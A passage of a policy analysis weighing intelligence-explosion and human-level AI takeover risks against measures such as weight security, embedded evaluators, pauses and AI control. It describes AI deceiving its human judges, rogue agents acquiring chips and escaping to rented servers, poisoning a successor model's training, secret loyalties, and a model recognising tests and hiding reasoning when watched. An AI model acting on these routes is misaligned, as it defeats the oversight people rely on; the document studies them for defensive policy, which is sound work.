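Cotra's 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex to do almost any work on a computer. Alex is rewarded when human judges approve of the results. The judges make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets a better score by deceiving them, and it learns to do whatever scores well. The company then runs many copies of Alex to do research. Technology advances so quickly that people lose track of what is happening, and the copies can achieve more of their goals by taking control than by continuing to please the judges.

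Much of this survives the deletion test. If the copies never produce AI far above human level, training still rewards deception and the copies still do an enormous amount of research. But loss of control becomes less certain, because a skilled person could still understand any piece of the research, even if people might not have time to check it all. The copies would also have to win by numbers and cooperation instead of superior ability, so the scenario would need the same assumptions as Karnofsky's.

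Safeguards could interrupt the scenario at different points. During training, judges could check results more carefully, perhaps with help from other AI systems, so that training rewards deception less often. Later, the company could refuse to give the copies more research until its staff could explain what the copies had already done. This would slow the company down, but it would help whether or not the copies were about to produce AI much better than themselves.

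A rogue deployment that secretly does its own AI research also starts at human level. METR judged in early 2026 that agents couldn't keep a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it, so the agents might need to become much more capable before they could win. They would need chips, which agents have already taken at least once. Fist and Khan write that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

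Even so, the agents would probably make slow progress on their own. Cotra's rule treats experiment compute and research labour as equally important, so if the agents had 1% of the company's supply of each, they would make discoveries at 1% of its pace. The company would stay far ahead as long as it kept doing research. The agents would do much better to copy the company's newest model, or to interfere with that model's training so that it shared their goals.

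That makes this kind of rogue deployment easier to stop early on. A company that can account for all its chips would have a good chance of noticing unauthorised experiments. Tight limits on who can copy a new model, and independent checks on the data and code used to train it, would make the agents' better options harder to carry out. If agents escaped to rented servers, the company would need cloud providers to find out who was renting their chips and for what. The treaty's monitoring of large clusters would also help.

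### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

An intelligence explosion could be disastrous even if the AI did exactly what its developers wanted. If AI research sped up and produced an aligned superintelligence, whoever controlled it could use it to seize power. This wouldn't be an AI takeover, because people would be in charge, but it could be just as hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it as a separate risk. Scher and colleagues warn that, as things stand, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence.

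Anyone who seizes a country by force today needs many soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing their work. A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only him, or a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to someone while they appeared to serve everyone. Large numbers of obedient human-level systems might be enough to seize power, though an intelligence explosion would also give those attempting it a lead that nobody else could match.

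According to Fist and Khan, companies already seem to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress became ten times faster, a company three months ahead of the public would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The company might use that lead to break into rivals' computers or influence voters before anyone outside knew what its models could do.

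This argument supports many of the measures for governing an explosion, such as reporting on internal models and slowing down while outsiders catch up. But it also implies that control by the developer is not enough. A company's monitors look for AI that disobeys the company, so they might not raise an alarm if the chief executive ordered the AI to help him seize power. Better control could help him by making the AI more reliable.

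Protection would have to come from people he couldn't dismiss. Outside auditors could check the instructions the company gives its internal models and look for secret loyalties in their training. The company could also require several people to approve any change to whom its models obey. It could train the models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, but this would give little protection if the same few people could secretly train that refusal away.

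A government could misuse its lead in the same way, and auditors who answered to that government would be no better placed to stop it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as high if the US government builds advanced AI in a race to dominate the field, and as medium under the plan they prefer, a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering chips in monitored buildings and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think it is much more dangerous to let a private company build superintelligence with little public oversight. That is plausible if superintelligence is near, but a halt lasting decades would give governments these powers for just as long.

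## Where the two sets of priorities support each other and where they conflict

A legislator who can't decide between the two arguments can still require AI companies to protect their model weights, let outside evaluators work on site, report incidents, and be able to stop a training run, since these measures make sense under both. The choices get harder when better control encourages companies to automate research faster, or when a pause would slow safety research too.

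### Guarding the weights

Protecting model weights from theft matters in both cases. If the danger is an intelligence explosion, a thief who steals a company's weights could continue the explosion after the company has stopped. If human-level systems are dangerous enough, the thief could run as many copies as they had chips for, without any of the company's monitoring. Defences against theft also restrain the model itself, because an agent that can't move its weights out of a data centre can't set itself up on a rented server.

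A model is easier to guard if it runs in few places. In his notes on Christiano's November interview, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile government once it runs on a large share of the world's AI chips through several cloud providers. There is at least some chance of protecting a model that stays inside the company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each data centre holding the weights has an independent 1% chance of losing them each year. A model in 50 data centres then has a yearly theft risk of about 40%. Holding back a dangerous model therefore also makes it easier to protect, but the company gives up revenue that would help pay for the protection.

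Supporters of security disagree about how much to keep secret. Christiano wants laboratories to protect their research methods as well as their model weights, whereas Plan A would have them publish the methods so that other countries can check what the laboratories are doing. Publishing makes more sense once an agreement limits everyone who could use the methods. Before then, it could help a careless developer catch up.

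### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's monitoring, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Evaluators working inside the company could find out how much research its AI systems are doing, which matters most if the danger is an intelligence explosion. They could also check whether its monitoring covers every agent, which matters most if the danger comes from human-level systems.

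Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started work.

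The six METR staff at Anthropic have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. That right matters because Anthropic cut from the report on research acceleration most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

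Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies. Critics still compare private evaluators to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and want governments to do the evaluations instead. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI.

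OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
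- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help OpenAI's researchers find faults.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

All four assignments are useful under the human-level argument, but none involves measuring how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, which is what someone who fears an intelligence explosion would want to know first.

The access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups really seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards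 exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. The six people Apollo is sending will at least be able to explain publicly the limits on their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the four-month pilot. This right can't replace access, but it lets readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

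### Incident reports and the power to stop

A single incident-reporting law could serve both sets of priorities if it required reports of two kinds of incident. People worried about human-level systems would benefit most from reports of agents that ignored their limits, because other companies could then look for the same weakness. For people worried about an intelligence explosion, the most useful report might instead describe an internal model that made an unexpected research advance.

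Companies currently have a lot of discretion over what to reveal. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, and the 80 may include many trivial cases. But a reporting law would let the public find out how many incidents there had been without a lawsuit.

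To stop a training run, a company needs a technical means of stopping it, someone with the authority to give the order, and enough money to survive the delay. If the danger is an intelligence explosion, the company has to stop before the next model is finished, but if the danger is human-level systems, it has to cut off agents that are already working, some of which may be on other people's computers.

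Christiano's second lecture suggests a reason to settle a government's authority to order a shutdown early. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that AI systems trying to undermine human control could recruit allies and set people against each other. If a government ordered a shutdown, ordinary people might not know whether an AI was out of control or the government was abusing its powers. Large numbers of persuasive human-level systems could cause this confusion, just as a superintelligence could. A government that had explained its powers in advance, and used them in small cases, would find it easier to convince people that an order was genuine.

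### Why Christiano wants to slow down now

In his interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He thought the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. These are his own judgements and, according to Christiano and Wiblin, he told his Toronto audience that no quantitative model or set of similar past events could supply a number.

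His expectations are based partly on AI's progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit, he thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade, and he asked what would follow if the same were true of machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but companies are also investing much more in automating it.

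He argues for acting before an intelligence explosion because model weights could be stolen. If a company held back a model it couldn't control, a less cautious rival might steal the weights, and the company could then no longer safely wait. Good security takes time to build, so he wants companies to slow down and build it before they have a model whose theft would be that dangerous.

This is a strong argument against planning to pause only when the danger is obvious. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because the reason for pausing ends once the company is secure. Companies may find a pause that ends at that point easier to accept than a halt until somebody solves alignment.

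But security alone would not make the next model safe. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, so his plan also needs AI control.

The third lecture was about what people should do. It covered transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what a slowdown would involve. Gibbs reports the lecturer's warning that AI systems can notice tests and adjust their behaviour, which is another reason to have evaluators who can see how a company trains its models.

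### What changed in his thinking

Christiano used to emphasise a more gradual loss of control. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, while he was still at OpenAI, he described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People must either approve the design without understanding it or reject it and permanently give up some of what AI could do for them. His 2019 account of failure extended this kind of dependence to the whole economy.

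In AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He said this would create a collective system much more powerful than people, who would have no alternative to it and whom it could stop from reversing the change. This is enough for the argument that human-level AI could take over, as long as the employees' goals conflict with people's.

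In both 2021 and 2026, Christiano expected people to lose the ability to stop before most of them wanted to. He first expected the cause to be dependence on AI workers, and now expects it to be a stolen model or a research process too fast to follow. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described the danger in much the same way in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano says his most obvious mistake was underestimating how fast AI would improve. He has changed his priorities because he now expects to have much less time, and he could change them back if the acceleration stopped.

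### Three pauses for safety

Companies paused in 2026, mostly for reasons that belong to the human-level argument. In August OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more tests. It also paused for 11 days in September after another model had reached the internet.

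Anthropic delayed its next model's main training for a different reason, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident was the cause, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay put into practice the slower pace he had called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the company planned to use the time for work that both arguments support.

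These cases show that companies can stop expensive training without a law or a treaty. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would stop an intelligence explosion. OpenAI could restart in September once it had fixed a leak, whereas a pause to prevent superintelligence might have to last until people knew how to align it.

Researchers can also keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, which IFP thinks is possible, a run that starts six weeks late could get about 30% more out of the same chips. A company that delays a run but continues its algorithmic research has stopped only part of the work Christiano wants it to stop.

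OpenAI's August pause also ended without a clear answer about whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez reports that the model recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though its testers had said they could not judge its safety. A pause gives people time to collect evidence, but someone still has to be willing to act on that evidence when a rival may be about to release a better model.

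### Could better control speed up the explosion?

Suppose a company will tolerate one serious act of sabotage a year and lets AI run 1,000 research projects. Better monitoring then halves the rate of successful sabotage per project, and the company responds by letting AI run 2,000. The risk from the early systems is unchanged, but the research that could produce superintelligence has sped up. If the main danger is a fast climb to superintelligence, better monitoring has made things worse.

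The best reply is that companies already do a lot of their research with AI and did not wait for good control first. If control researchers stopped work, competition would probably keep companies automating with weaker safeguards. The reply would be less persuasive if a law made companies prove their safeguards before automating more, because better control would then directly permit faster research.

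Legislators could reduce the conflict by limiting automation regardless of how good a company's safeguards are. InfoCom reports that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would let its latest model help with research 88% of the time, while a 90-day wait would reduce that to 25%. Older models could still do research during the wait, so the feedback loop would slow but not stop. The safety team would also have some time to study the new model before it helps with research.

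### Could control hide the warnings?

Many people expect a slowdown to follow public alarm. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes a route in which outrage at many different harms creates a coalition against AI companies, and supporting the industry becomes politically damaging. Control could prevent those harms and so remove this route to a slowdown. Altman, for example, promised evaluators employee-like access after details of the Hugging Face attack had become public, and he might never have done so if OpenAI's monitors had stopped the agents within half an hour.

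But learning from accidents becomes more dangerous as AI improves. Christiano warned in his interview that people might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving a far more capable model. If it takes an accident like that to persuade governments, they might be unable to contain it.

People can also become alarmed without an accident. METR's measurements at Anthropic led many informed people to expect superintelligence sooner, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's main scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt suggests using roughly human-level AI to demonstrate what more advanced systems might do. The demonstrations would strengthen the case for slowing down if they looked dangerous, and would be some evidence that people should worry less if they looked safe.

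A prevented attack will probably never alarm the public as much as one with victims, but funders of control research could make up some of the difference by requiring companies that use the research to publish the attempted attacks they catch.

### What an early pause could waste

A pause that begins too soon could make the next one harder to get. Mowshowitz thinks AI could pass a point of no return in 2027, but he also tells readers to prepare for life to still look mostly normal in 2029. He expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that everyone who warned about it was wrong. Politicians who had supported a costly pause that year would be easy to attack.

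That would be a mistake, since Christiano's one-in-three estimate leaves a two-in-three chance of no superintelligence within the year. Voters may still reason that way. Supporters of an early pause can guard against this by promising results that would be valuable anyway, such as secure model weights. One pause also doesn't seem to rule out the next, since OpenAI paused in August and again in September. But those were brief pauses by one company, and a national pause would have many more opponents.

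An early pause could also keep safety researchers from getting the models they most need to study. Some kinds of deception might appear only in more capable AI, and better models might do more of the safety research. But Rodriguez points out that researchers could keep studying existing models if companies stopped building stronger ones. A delay can also free people to work on safety. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and other safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow.

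The objection is stronger for a pause that lasts years. Researchers would still have plenty to learn after a few months from models they have barely studied, but after five years they might be solving problems that the next generation of AI would not have.

### Now, near human level, or on a trigger

Geoffrey Irving agrees with Christiano that governments should slow AI development now. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects superintelligence in two to three years and complains that the heads of AI companies want to slow down only if everyone else does. Acting now makes most sense if preparing for a longer pause will take most of the remaining time.

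In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt on AI Control, Timelines, and Slowing Down Around Human-Level AI*, Greenblatt argues for waiting until AI can compete with the best humans and then coordinating to slow down. He says people disagree too much about the risks before then, but would recognise that such systems are powerful. He also thinks systems at that level are less likely to be misaligned and easier to work with than much smarter ones. People would use control as a stopgap while getting useful work out of these systems, until they had good reason to trust AI more fully.

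Greenblatt's plan works only if AI stays near human level long enough to reach an agreement. If AI would take six months to pass through that range at today's pace, it would take less than three weeks at ten times that pace. Greenblatt was also speaking when GPT-4o was a leading model. AI has since come much closer to the level at which he wanted to slow down, so the time to act may now be nearly the same under his advice and Christiano's.

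A third option is to agree on a trigger in advance. A company names a dangerous capability and promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further. According to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR developed this idea for company safety policies in 2023, with advice from Christiano and others. A trigger avoids an unnecessary pause, and people may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know who it will hurt.

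Triggers fail if nobody can tell when they have been reached or if companies ignore them. Astra's ability to recognise tests makes it harder to tell when a trigger has been reached. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. Christiano now doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice trouble and respond in time. If he is right, people need to slow down before they can rely on the kind of trigger he helped to develop.

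Amodei (2026) proposes a mixture of these options in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to slow progress now and let regulators block a model whose capabilities have outgrown its safeguards. Congressman Greg Casar replied that people must ban AI too powerful for them to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

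Some of this disagreement is about what other countries would do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, better ways of checking on China could change his mind. Otherwise, the dispute is about whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

People who disagree about when to pause AI development can still prepare for a pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the case for "building the brakes" is quite strong, and that the hard questions are whether particular restraints would work and whether they would do more good than harm, especially internationally.

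### Choosing without knowing which argument is right

Suppose the funder who compared pacing with control can also pay for weight security, at the same cost. She puts the total risk of takeover at 40% but is unsure how to divide it between an explosion and human-level systems. She keeps Irving's optimistic estimate that pacing removes 12% of the explosion risk. After learning that Astra often recognised tests, she lowers her estimate of control's chance of success from 60% to 40%, which means control removes about 14% of the human-level risk.

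She also allows for side effects. Pacing adds 2% to the human-level risk, because companies run untrusted systems for longer before they can replace them with safer ones. Control removes 2% of the explosion risk by protecting early research from sabotage. She guesses that weight security would remove 9% of the explosion risk and 8% of the human-level risk. All these numbers are invented. The last three columns show how many percentage points each grant would take off the total risk.

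| Grant | Explosion risk removed | Human-level risk removed | If the risks are 30% and 10% | If they are 20% and 20% | If they are 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 12% | −2% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Control | 2% | 14% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Weight security | 9% | 8% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

In each of the last three columns, the explosion risk comes first. Weight security is narrowly the best grant in two of the three cases and is worth nearly the same in all of them. It is the best choice if she attributes between about 18 and 31 of the 40 points to an explosion. Below that range she should fund control, and above it she should fund pacing. If the last case were true, she would give up 3.8 points compared with the best grant by choosing pacing, but only 1.1 by choosing security.

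Her choice would stay the same even if she greatly changed her estimate of how likely each argument is. But if security removed only half as much risk, it would be worth about 1.7 points in every case, which is less than control. She should therefore ask security experts whether they could keep out a determined government before she spends more time estimating the odds of an intelligence explosion.

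Christiano's argument would also change the order in which she funds pacing and security. Suppose pacing would remove 12% of explosion risk, but theft would reduce that to 4% unless security improved. Even if she attributed all 40 points to an explosion, pacing alone would then remove 1.6 points and security alone 3.6. She should therefore fund security first, and pacing once the weights were safe enough for a pause to hold.
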